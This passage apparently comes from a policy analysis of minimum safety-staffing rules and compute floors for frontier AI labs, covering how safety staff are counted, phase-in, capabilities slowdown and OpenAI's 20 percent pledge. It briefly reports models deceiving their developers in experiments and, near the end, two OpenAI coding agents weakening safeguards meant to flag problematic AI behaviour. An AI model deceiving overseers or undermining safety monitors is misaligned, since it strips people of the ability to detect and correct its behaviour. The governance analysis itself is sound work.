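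AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so it would rather have labs publish their safety research than ask a regulator to sort it. If this is right, dual-use will be the largest of the three categories at most labs, and how much dual-use work counts toward the minimum will affect compliance more than whether the minimum is a third or a half.

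## Writing the rule on who is counted and what share is required

Two inspectors could agree on which research counts as safety and still report very different safety shares for the same lab. One might divide by all employees and the other by research staff, or one might count people and the other hours. The rule's drafters have to settle these questions in advance, and a hypothetical lab shows how much the answers can change the reported share.

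The lab has 5,000 employees, including 1,200 research staff. Of the research staff, 150 work on alignment and interpretability, 100 run evaluations, and 800 do capabilities work. The other 150 work in post-training, which turns a newly trained model into a usable assistant, and spend half their time on safety. Outside research, 200 people work on security and content policy, for example protecting the model's weights from theft or deciding which requests it should refuse.

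### Which companies the rule covers

Some proposed AI laws apply to any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the line at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this is a poor test. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the line. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to decide which companies are covered using a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development (R&D). A company-level measure suits a staffing rule because the rule regulates a company's workforce rather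 than a particular model.

SB 27, a bill that reached the California legislature in December 2026, comes close to this approach. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months, including computing power and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill mostly limits how labs use computing power, but a staffing rule could use the same test for coverage. A spending test would also cover a lab with 80 researchers and $5 billion in chips, which a rule that began at 500 employees would miss.

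Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they see two gaps in its coverage. Only R&D on models above the 10^25 line counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could do much of its research on smaller models and stay exempt. Startups below the threshold could also do research that later reaches the large labs. A staffing rule could close most of the first gap by counting all spending on general-purpose models, whatever their size. It could narrow the second by adding a supplier's researchers to a lab's total whenever the lab pays for their work, though this would miss research shared informally.

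### Who belongs in the denominator

If we count only alignment and interpretability as safety, safety staff make up 3 percent of the invented lab's employees, or 12.5 percent of its research staff. A minimum of half makes no sense as a share of all employees, because even if all 1,200 researchers worked on safety, they would be only 24 percent of the company.

The drafter can use the definition of research staff in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current edition of a standard that government statisticians have used to count researchers since 1963. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy countries, but statistical offices around the world use the manual. It defines R&D personnel as people who contribute directly to research by running experiments, managing projects, writing up results or providing a dedicated service to a project. Canteen staff, security guards and the central finance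 office do not count. An accountant who works for a single research team counts, but one in the general accounting branch who handles several teams' budgets does not.

The manual divides R&D personnel into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff. Researchers are professionals "engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge", including managers who plan the scientific side of the work. Technicians carry out technical tasks, usually under a researcher's supervision. The category depends on a person's actual tasks, not on job title, degree, seniority or type of contract. If a staffing rule used this test, a lab could not shrink its denominator by giving its capabilities engineers a new title.

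But the drafter should not adopt the widest category. Suppose the lab also had 1,000 people on site who rated chatbot answers for its experiments. Counting them as R&D personnel would lower the safety share from 20.8 to 11.4 percent, and the share would then depend mostly on how much rating the lab did in-house. Counting only people who design, run or analyse experiments would include the manual's category of researchers and many of its technicians, but exclude the raters.

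The 200 people in security and content policy are harder to classify. A thief who stole the weights could undo much of the lab's safety work, so a lab has a fair argument for including the people who prevent this. But most of the 200 do not run experiments on models. If the rule includes them, it has to count them in both the numerator and the denominator. If every post-training researcher also counts as safety staff, the share is then 600 out of 1,400, or 42.9 percent. If the lab added the 200 only to the numerator, it would report 600 out of 1,200 and appear to have reached exactly half.

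The Frascati definitions distinguish research from other work but not safety research from capabilities research. Statisticians also wrote them for surveys, where a wrong answer usually has little consequence for a company. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which is about limits on computing power, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. They consider it less harmful to count harmless work as capabilities than to let capabilities work pass as something else. Under a staffing rule with the same default, a researcher would count as safety staff only if the lab could show that they do safety work.

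### People, hours or pay

The lab's safety share depends on the unit used to count the post-training group. If everyone who does some safety work counts as one person, the lab has 400 safety staff, a share of 33.3 percent. If each person counts only under their main team, it has 250, or 20.8 percent. In full-time equivalents, the 150 post-training researchers add 75, which brings the total to 325, or 27.1 percent.

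The OECD prefers full-time equivalents for comparing countries, and calculates them as

FTE = hours spent on the work / hours in a normal full-time year.

A full-time employee who spends 40 percent of their time on research for half the year counts as 0.2 FTE. Nobody can count as more than 1 FTE, however long their hours. Without this cap, someone who works 30 hours a week on safety and 30 on capabilities could count as 0.75 of a safety researcher against a 40-hour week, even though they spend only half their time on safety.

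Counting people is simpler but much easier to inflate. If the 800 capabilities researchers each spent one day a year on a safety project, a headcount that included them would give the lab a safety share of 100 percent. The OECD advises statisticians to check whether anyone who contributes less than 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, is doing enough to count. Even with a minimum, headcount and FTE can diverge, as *More researchers doing less research*, an analysis of French corporate R&D, illustrates. It also notes that Russia's FTE figure slightly exceeds its headcount, which is impossible and probably means the headcount is wrong. An inspector could check a lab's figures for the same inconsistency.

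Counting full-time equivalents requires some record of how people spend their time, and researchers dislike timesheets. A rounding rule would reduce the number of people who need them. In *Personell (R&D)*, Eustat, the Basque statistics office, counts anyone who spends at least 90 percent of the working day on R&D as full-time and uses fractions only for people between 10 and 90 percent. At the invented lab, if everyone else works entirely on safety or entirely on capabilities, only the 150 people in post-training would have to estimate their hours.

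The rule could also measure safety's share of research pay. If the 250 safety researchers earn $600,000 each on average and the other 950 earn $1 million, safety has 20.8 percent of the people but gets 13.6 percent of the payroll. Labs already keep payroll records for tax purposes, and these would show whether a lab had filled its safety teams with its lowest-paid staff. But a lab could increase its share by raising safety researchers' pay, and much of the pay at AI companies comes as stock whose value keeps changing, so pay works better as a cross-check than as the main measure. The OECD similarly recommends checking that counts of research staff are consistent with spending on them.

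The table shows the share under each definition and how many people the lab would have to move from capabilities to safety to reach a third or a half.

| Who counts as safety staff | Safety staff / total | Share | Moves to reach a third | Moves to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability, out of all employees | 150 / 5,000 | 3% | Not possible | Not possible |
| The same people, out of research staff | 150 / 1,200 | 12.5% | 250 | 450 |
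| Plus evaluations | 250 / 1,200 | 20.8% | 150 | 350 |
| Plus post-training in FTE | 325 / 1,200 | 27.1% | 75 | 275 |
| Plus post-training as whole people | 400 / 1,200 | 33.3% | 0 | 200 |
| Plus security and content policy, on both sides | 600 / 1,400 | 42.9% | 0 | 100 |

Under the loosest definition, the lab could reach half by moving 100 people. Under the strictest workable definition, it would have to move 250 to reach a third. A legislature could therefore announce a higher required share and still pass a weaker rule.

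### Contractors, affiliates and junior staff

Labs buy a lot of research help from outside. The OECD counts outside workers if they are fully part of the organisation's own projects and work under its management. It excludes services bought from a supplier that decides which people to send. A self-employed evaluator who works within the lab's team would therefore count, but a testing firm that delivers a finished report would not. If the invented lab had 100 such self-employed evaluators, adding them to both its safety staff and its total staff would raise its safety share from 20.8 to 26.9 percent.

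The OECD also recommends reporting employees and outside workers separately. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, warns that some countries exclude outside workers from their headcounts, which makes comparisons less reliable. The same problem would arise if some labs counted outside workers and others didn't. A contractor who worked for two labs could also be counted as a full worker at both unless the regulator compared names.

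Counting staff at affiliates is simpler in principle. Suppose 200 of the lab's capabilities researchers work for a subsidiary abroad. If the lab reports only its domestic company, its reported safety share rises to 25 percent although nobody has changed jobs. Eurostat collects business R&D figures by enterprise, an organisational unit with some autonomy in its decisions that may include several legal companies. A staffing rule could similarly count every researcher whose work the lab's management directs, in any country, so that the share doesn't depend on how the company arranges its subsidiaries.

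Neither headcounts nor hours measure experience. A recent graduate and a research director each count as one, and the Frascati categories leave out seniority by design. That is sensible for statistics, but in a quota it would give labs a reason to fill safety teams with beginners. The rule could require the minimum share at each pay grade as well as overall. If 240 of the 1,200 researchers were senior, a minimum of half would require 120 senior people in safety. Labs might respond by promoting people early, so the inspector would still need to compare pay.

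### When to count and how to phase it in

For headcounts, the OECD recommends a single date, preferably the same for everybody. A single date is convenient for a survey but risky for a rule with penalties, because staffing on one day may not be typical. Suppose the lab takes on 60 safety fellows for four months a year. If they are there on the day of the count, the lab's safety share is 24.6 percent. Over the whole year they add only 20 full-time equivalents, and the share is 22.1 percent. An average over the year is fairer, and monthly payroll records would make it easy to calculate.

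A phase-in gives labs time to hire, but the order of the steps matters. SB 27 would begin limiting computing power for R&D in April 2027, while independent checks of how labs divide their computing power would start only in October 2028. Lifland and colleagues object that this leaves 18 months with weak verification. A staffing rule could begin with a year of audited reporting and no minimum. The regulator could then use the audited figures to set the minimum.

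A phase-in can also be too slow. Lifland and colleagues each give 2027 as their median forecast for when AI will be better than the best human researchers at AI research, and they worry that even April may be too late. If they are right, a four-year schedule would take full effect after the period it was meant for. Forecasts like these are very uncertain, but they are a reason to set an early first step, such as requiring a quarter of research staff within a year, even if the requirement for half has to wait.

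### How the rule slows capabilities work

Take the count of 250 safety staff, which leaves 950 other researchers. To reach half without moving anyone, the lab would have to hire 700 people, giving it 950 on each side. If instead it moves existing staff, 350 transfers give it 600 on each side. A transfer does twice as much as a hire because it adds to one side and subtracts from the other. In general, with N research staff, S of them in safety and a required share s,

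transfers = sN − S, and hires = (sN − S) / (1 − s).

The 350 transfers would cut the rest of the research staff by 37 percent, from 950 to 600. To meet a minimum of one third, the lab would need either 150 transfers, which would cut the rest of the staff by 16 percent, or 225 hires.

Cutting staff by 37 percent, from 950 to 600 people, would probably slow capabilities research by less than 37 percent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In Gan's main scenario, research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so halving the computing power reduces the speed by only 29 percent. Gan's model doesn't cover staff, but if staff worked the same way, the cut would slow capabilities research by about 20 percent.

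Meeting the requirement through hiring also slows capabilities work, though less visibly. Suppose the lab was going to expand its research staff by 20 percent a year anyway. If every new researcher went into safety, safety staff would make up half the total in about two and a half years with no transfers. But the capabilities staff would stay at 950 throughout. Under ordinary growth, it would have passed 1,600 by the end of the third year.

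Some supporters would welcome this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving resources away from capabilities research in order to slow it down. It estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. In the paper's example, capabilities research starts with 64 percent of the lab's computing power, so the limit would cut its share by more than three-quarters. A staffing rule would slow the research much less, especially if the remaining capabilities staff kept all the chips.

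Slowing research also has mixed effects on risk. In Gan's model, it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends longer at each level, with a model that could do harm every month it is in use. Whether the delay reduces risk overall depends on how much safety researchers learn from it. A legislature should at least debate the rule as a way of slowing research, since companies will describe it that way.

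### Half, a third or a rising share

A minimum of half leaves room for error. If a third of the people a lab counts as safety staff are really doing something else, a reported share of half is actually a third, while a reported share of a third is only 22 percent. Half is also easy to explain, though neither advantage shows that it is the right amount.

A simple model shows what one would have to believe. Suppose progress in safety and in capabilities each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, and that a unit of safety progress is worth w times a unit of capabilities progress. The best division of staff then gives safety a share of

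w² / (1 + w²).

In this model, half is the right share if safety progress and capabilities progress are equally valuable. A third is right if safety progress is worth about 0.7 times as much as capabilities progress, and the invented lab's 20.8 percent implies that it values safety progress about half as much. The model is far too simple to set policy, but it shows that the choice between a third and a half depends on how much safety progress is worth relative to capabilities progress. Someone who thinks faster capabilities progress is harmful in itself would want more than half, and a company that profits from that progress will want much less.

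A one-third requirement is easier to meet and would do less damage if the legislature is wrong about the value of extra safety staff. But the invented lab already complies under a loose definition of safety staff, so the requirement may change nothing unless the drafter is strict about who counts.

Another option is to let the share rise as models become more capable. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes this for computing power, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, the ECI. The 25 percent is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. To set the timing, ptd compares the roughly $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion from a 2026 hack that ptd considers the most damaging AI attack so far, a gap of seven or eight doublings. ptd assumes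 that the danger doubles with every five points on the index. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169, so ptd estimates that a Chernobyl-sized AI disaster becomes possible at around 205.

ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because much of a plant's safety spending goes on equipment and buildings, which says little about how many researchers a lab needs. Still, a rising share answers the complaint that one number cannot suit both today's models and much stronger ones.

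Gan's model supports the opposite timing. In its main scenario, a lab should give safety more computing power relative to customers at the start and less later, because what safety researchers learn early reduces risk at every later stage. The same may be true of staff, especially because new researchers take time to become useful. If the required share rose only when models became dangerous, much of the research would come too late to be used.

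The case against any fixed share is that labs differ in how well they use their safety staff. One may study its models' failures closely with a small team, while another with twice the staff repeats published work. A legislature could instead require labs to publish their safety share and let customers, employees and investors respond. This would cost little and would produce the data now missing, but it relies on those groups to press labs to change. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If so, publishing the figures would show the problem but do little to change anyone's incentives.

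Gan also offers some support for a fixed share. In the scenarios tested, committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as choosing the share afterwards. This did not hold when safety work also advanced capabilities, as much of it does in practice.

### Whether there are enough people

Four labs the size of the hypothetical lab would together need 2,800 new safety researchers to reach a 50% share by hiring. The volunteer's September 2025 list put technical safety staff worldwide at about 620. Even if that is an undercount, the labs could not hire 2,800 experienced people at once.

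Beginners are easier to find. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, which suggests that many more people want to do the work, though it doesn't show how many of them could do it well.

The supply of people to supervise the new hires is a tighter limit. Hiring managers in the field report that experienced researchers are scarce, so they choose juniors who can work with little guidance. If one experienced researcher can train four newcomers, the invented lab's 700 hires would need 175 supervisors out of a safety staff of 250. Most of the lab's existing safety research would slow down while those supervisors taught.

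Transfers ease this problem considerably. A capabilities researcher already knows how to train models and run experiments, and much safety work uses the same skills. Moving 350 people would take about 88 supervisors at the same ratio, and probably fewer, since the newcomers would need less teaching. Good research managers also don't have to be outstanding researchers, so some could come from elsewhere in the company. But some transferred staff would not want to work on safety, and a few would leave for a company that let them continue capabilities work.

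The 600th safety researcher at a lab will probably contribute less than the 60th, because labs staff the most promising projects first. If safety progress grows with the square root of headcount, going from 250 to 600 people, an increase of 140 percent, would raise progress by only 55 percent. The usual reply is that safety teams are still so small that nobody is working on some problems. That is plausible at a lab with 20 safety researchers but less so at one with 400, which is another reason to phase the rule in and review the results before the final step.

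### Rivals outside the rule

A binding rule protects a lab from losing ground to rivals only if the rule covers those rivals too. Domestic rivals are easier to cover, because a spending threshold would bring them in as they grew. Foreign companies would not be covered unless their own governments passed similar rules.

AI Futures Project replies that slowing American labs would also slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method known as distillation, and can steal algorithms or weights. Weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This argument holds only for the part of China's progress that depends on copying. A foreign lab that mostly did its own research would still narrow the gap.

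The slowdown would also be smaller than people who raise this objection often assume. On the rough estimate above, a minimum of half would slow capabilities research by about a fifth, and a minimum of one third by about 8 percent. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months is decisive may still find that too much.

### Regulating risk instead of staff

The most common alternative is to let labs decide their own staffing but require each to keep the risk from its models below a set limit. A lab would be free to meet the limit with 50 safety researchers if it could, and a lab with 600 would still have to stop if it exceeded the limit. This approach targets the harm itself, whereas a lab can satisfy a staffing rule by employing 600 people who discover nothing useful.

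A risk limit works only if someone can measure the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to detect them. For example, experiments have found models deceiving their developers, but it is unclear how well these results predict behaviour in ordinary use. Dangerous properties are also likely to appear during training, when a model is hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that regulation should for now help governments and the public understand the risks, both before and after clear dangers emerge.

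There is little agreement on methods for reducing risk either. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals from industry, civil society, academia, a state legislature and Congress. Most of them depended on having enough people with AI expertise, but they differed on which techniques work best. A staffing rule would require labs to employ people who might find a technique that works, without requiring the government to choose one. Some of those people would work on the measurements that a risk limit needs.

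The two kinds of rule can also be combined. A legislature could set a staffing minimum now, with an expiry date, and once regulators trust independent risk tests, allow a lower share for any lab that passes them. Labs would then have a commercial reason to help develop the tests, but also a reason to argue for easy ones.

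## How to count AI agents and computing power

The counts so far include only people. Researchers at frontier labs now hand much of their work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor. Agents write code, start experiments and monitor training runs, but payroll records don't include them. If capabilities researchers use far more agents than safety researchers do, a safety share based on staff will overstate how much of the lab's research is about safety.

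### How much of the research agents do

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

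Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but said that agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

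In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, the amount the hypothetical lab in the previous section paid a safety researcher. At the 90th percentile, use reached $23,000 a day. These numbers go out of date quickly. In mid-August the median was only a little over $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and Emberson reports the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase comes from researchers switching to more expensive models.

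Measuring agents by running time gives a similar result. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and by October they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher.

### Equal staff, unequal effort

Suppose the hypothetical lab has met a minimum of half, with 600 safety researchers and 600 capabilities researchers. On average, each runs 5.7 agent workdays per day, as at OpenAI, but safety researchers run only 2 and capabilities researchers run 9.4. The research effort of each group, in human workdays, is

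effort = n(1 + qa),

where n is the number of researchers, a is the agent workdays each one runs per day, and q is the value of an agent workday compared with a human one.

Nobody knows q, but one of OpenAI's surveys supports a rough guess. The median respondent, out of 101, would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents add two-thirds of a person's work per researcher. Dividing that by 5.7 agent workdays gives a q of about 0.12.

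| Value of an agent workday | Safety effort | Capabilities effort | Safety's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, so only people count | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 0.12 of a human workday | 744 | 1,277 | 37% |
| The same as a human workday | 1,800 | 6,240 | 22% |

The lab complies with the staffing rule in every row, but unless agents contribute nothing, most of its research effort goes to capabilities. The split between 2 and 9.4 is invented, and safety researchers at a real lab might use more AI than capabilities researchers do. Still, a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use at OpenAI uses almost ten times as much as the median researcher, so large gaps between teams are possible.

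Agents also weaken the rule as a way of slowing capabilities work. The earlier estimate that a minimum of half would slow this work by about a fifth assumed that the remaining researchers kept working as before. A lab could instead give them their transferred colleagues' agents and chips. Computing power can move easily between projects, as it did after OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons in August 2026. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent, and extra work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

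### Counting agents or counting chips

If a regulator counted agents as staff by converting their running time into full-time equivalents, a lab could easily inflate the count by leaving slow agents working on safety tasks all night. Counting dollars would rely on list prices that the lab sets itself. Counting completed tasks would require someone to judge thousands of results a day.

A compute floor, a minimum share of computing power for safety, avoids most of this. Agents and experiments run on the same chips, so one total covers both. Larsen and Dean describe the records it would need. A lab would log every job with its chip-hours, the person responsible, and links to any further jobs that an agent started. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor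 would check them.

The auditor would also have to make sure that the lab had no other chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a lab can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computing power. Hidden chips matter less for a small safety floor than for a cap on capabilities research, but they would still make the safety share look larger than it is.

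One lab has published a figure that could help regulators set a minimum share of computing power for safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one week and excludes computing power used for customers. In an example by Larsen and Dean, research takes 68 percent of a lab's computing power. If Anthropic's split were similar, safety work would get about 4 percent of its total. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have independent evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

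The rule would also have to say whether a safety floor covers only research or monitoring as well. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a lab used 20 units of computing power on monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring would take up a sixth of its total. If monitoring counted, the lab would be two-thirds of the way to a 25 percent floor before running any safety experiments. Monitoring is useful, but it protects today's models and may teach researchers little about the next ones, so labs should account for it separately.

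A compute floor could replace the staffing rule or work alongside it. As a replacement, it would still work as labs automate research, and a lab couldn't meet it by renaming a team. But some safety research needs few chips, and a lab could use up its quota on one large, uninformative experiment. People also still choose what to study. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers set the priorities and that high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced. A lab that reserved a quarter of its chips for safety but had only five people to direct them would waste most of them. For now, the floor works better as a supplement, though the case for relying on it alone will get stronger if agents take over the planning too.

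### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known compute floor is OpenAI's voluntary pledge of 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI made the pledge when it announced Superalignment, a new team whose job was to find ways within four years to control AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

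OpenAI described its promise differently. In a letter to US senators that summer, it said the pledge was at least 20 percent for AI safety over several years and was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It said it was still keeping the commitment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same claim in public. Critics replied that the original announcement had introduced the team and the computing power together, and few readers in 2023 would have understood it any other way. Without records of how OpenAI divided its chips, outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept even the broader promise.

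The wording was ambiguous. If a lab had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled that every year, it would have a total of 1,500 units over four years. Twenty percent of the first year's supply, provided once, is 20 units, or 1.3 percent of the total. The same 20 units every year would make 80, or 5.3 percent. Twenty percent of each year's supply would make 300. A lab could defend any of the three as "20 percent", though the largest is 15 times the smallest. A binding minimum would need to specify the total it applies to, the period and the work that qualifies, and require records of all three.

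### Publishing instead of classifying

A compute floor still seems to require someone to decide which computing jobs are safety research. To avoid this, AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal would have auditors enforce publication instead.

The floor would start at around 5 percent of a lab's computing power. AI Futures Project chose a level low enough that it wouldn't matter much if the lab used all of it for capabilities. By the rough estimate above, 5 percent is also close to the share Anthropic already devotes to safety, so the first stage would mainly test the procedure.

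The lab would have to publish the results of every job it ran on this computing power. It would also have to publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal how its models are built. Safety researchers who needed to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors case by case. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to make sure that any advance in capabilities was published. A lab could also meet the floor by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

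The regulator would then adjust the terms until the arrangement produced useful safety research without advancing capabilities much, and would raise the floor to around 25 percent.

The proposal relies on competition to discourage cheating. Suppose a lab uses its safety quota to find a way to train models at half the cost. It pays for all the experiments and then has to publish the method, which gives it to every rival. It would do better to run that project on its other chips and keep the result to itself. The auditors therefore only have to check that the lab published its work on a project such as reward hacking or model oversight, not decide whether the project is really safety research.

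The incentive is weaker for some kinds of work. A lab with far more chips than its rivals might gain more than they do from a published training method, because it could apply the method at a larger scale. Publication also doesn't stop a lab from filling its quota with easy, dull experiments that no one will read. Some safety results are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to help make a weapon. The appeals process could cover those, but the auditors would have many appeals to hear because a quarter of a lab's computing power would be at stake.

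Requiring labs to publish the code for their experiments may do the most harm to safety research itself. A lab won't want its researchers to use the code and methods behind its best models, because rivals would learn from them. Safety researchers would then have to work on older or simplified systems, and a method that works there may fail on the model the lab sells. AI Futures Project recognises this trade-off and is unsure how much secrecy to allow. Publishing would also help Chinese companies, which is one reason that, in a purely American scheme, AI Futures Project would require openness only for safety research.

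It considers another version about as good as this one. Labs would keep their safety research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate, as described earlier, how much each lab's best models could gain from it. The regulator would adjust the floor according to that gain. Researchers could then work freely on production models, but auditors would again have to answer the questions that publishing the research was meant to avoid.

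### How much a floor would slow progress

AI Futures Project modelled a much stronger package than a safety floor alone. Labs would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. With the 5 percent spillover described earlier, capabilities research effectively gets 10 percent. The limits would begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, and project members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

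It concludes that the package would provide much more time while AI was rapidly improving AI, but that most of the extra time would come when models were still relatively weak. It argues that the time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and stronger models could help with safety research. For comparison, it modelled a ban on using any model less than nine months old for AI research, which allowed faster progress than the package at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

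Most of the slowdown in the package comes from the customer minimum. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, cutting capabilities research from 64 percent of computing power, as in Larsen and Dean's example, to 10 percent slows it by about 60 percent. With only the 25 percent safety floor, a lab that took all the extra computing power from capabilities research would still have 43 percent left for that research, or 48 percent with the spillover. With the spillover, the slowdown would be about 13 percent, less than the fifth estimated for a staffing minimum of half.

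Giving safety research more computing power may matter more than slowing capabilities research. Gan asks whether the extra computing power should come from capabilities research or from customers. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, doing so early on still cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, or from 75 to 51 percent under a more pessimistic starting assumption. Of the rules tested, the best one that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how much researchers learn from extra computing power, which nobody has measured at a lab. But if Gan is even roughly right, reserving at least 70 percent of computing power for customers would limit the source that safety research can draw on without delaying new capabilities.

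### Floors that wait for a threshold

Two other proposals would take effect only when AI reaches a certain point. One is ptd's demand, described earlier, for 25 percent by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's index. ptd acknowledges that this is late and small. In AI Futures Project's model, AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task scores about 210, only five points higher. Other plans would leave less than 20 percent of computing power for research. ptd defends the number by arguing that labs might accept it, which would set a precedent for stronger rules.

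The Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, proposes an if-then plan. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and talent to other work, such as safety research, defences for society at large, or serving customers and building new applications.

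IFP's plan is closer to a staffing rule than the others, because it would move people as well as chips. But it sets no minimum for safety, so a lab could respond by putting everyone on products. IFP also hasn't chosen the thresholds, and it mostly recommends preparations, such as better technology for checking how labs use their chips. It prefers measures that have few downsides if the risks never appear. ptd's plan specifies a number and a trigger, which makes it easier to enforce but more likely to be wrong.

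A threshold for automated research also depends on evidence that labs control. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A regulator could let a lab keep such evidence from the public, but would need to see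 all of it to decide whether the lab had crossed a threshold.

### Whether an agent hour is worth the same in safety research

A compute floor treats an hour of agent time on safety as equal to an hour on capabilities, but the hour on safety may accomplish less. Agents do best on tasks with a clear goal and a score, such as making a program run faster. Safety researchers often have to work out what to measure first, and a reassuring result may only show that the test was poor.

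The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents are as useful for safety research as for capabilities research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 percent. The problem had a measurable score, so the result may not carry over to vaguer problems. GPT-6 Astra reportedly underperforms on safety research tasks, but no supporting test results have surfaced. OpenAI's success rates of 79 and 25 percent don't answer the question, since they compare types of task rather than safety with capabilities.

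If agents are worse at safety research than at capabilities research, counting their hours equally for both would make safety's share look too large. In the table row where an agent workday is worth as much as a human one, safety has 22 percent of the effort, but its share falls to 16 percent if agents are only half as useful for safety. A regulator could require more agent hours for safety to make up the difference, but the right adjustment might change with every new model, and labs would argue over it each time.

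A gap like this would also make human safety researchers more valuable, because they would do the work that agents do badly. They are needed to check the agents too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A lab that met its staffing minimum by giving safety research to agents like those would need people who could notice when the agents had undermined the research. The minimum should therefore count only people, and labs should report agent hours separately.

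## How to separate the teams

A lab can meet the minimum share while the executives in charge of launches still control what safety researchers do, so the proposal also requires separation. The rule has to specify how much separation is required, because the word could mean anything from a line in an employment contract to a different company.

### Five degrees of separation

The weakest form of separation is a distinct job title. The hypothetical lab records 600 people as safety staff, but they keep working in mixed teams. Titles cost almost nothing and help an inspector count people, but they protect very little because the same manager still assigns the work and writes the performance review.

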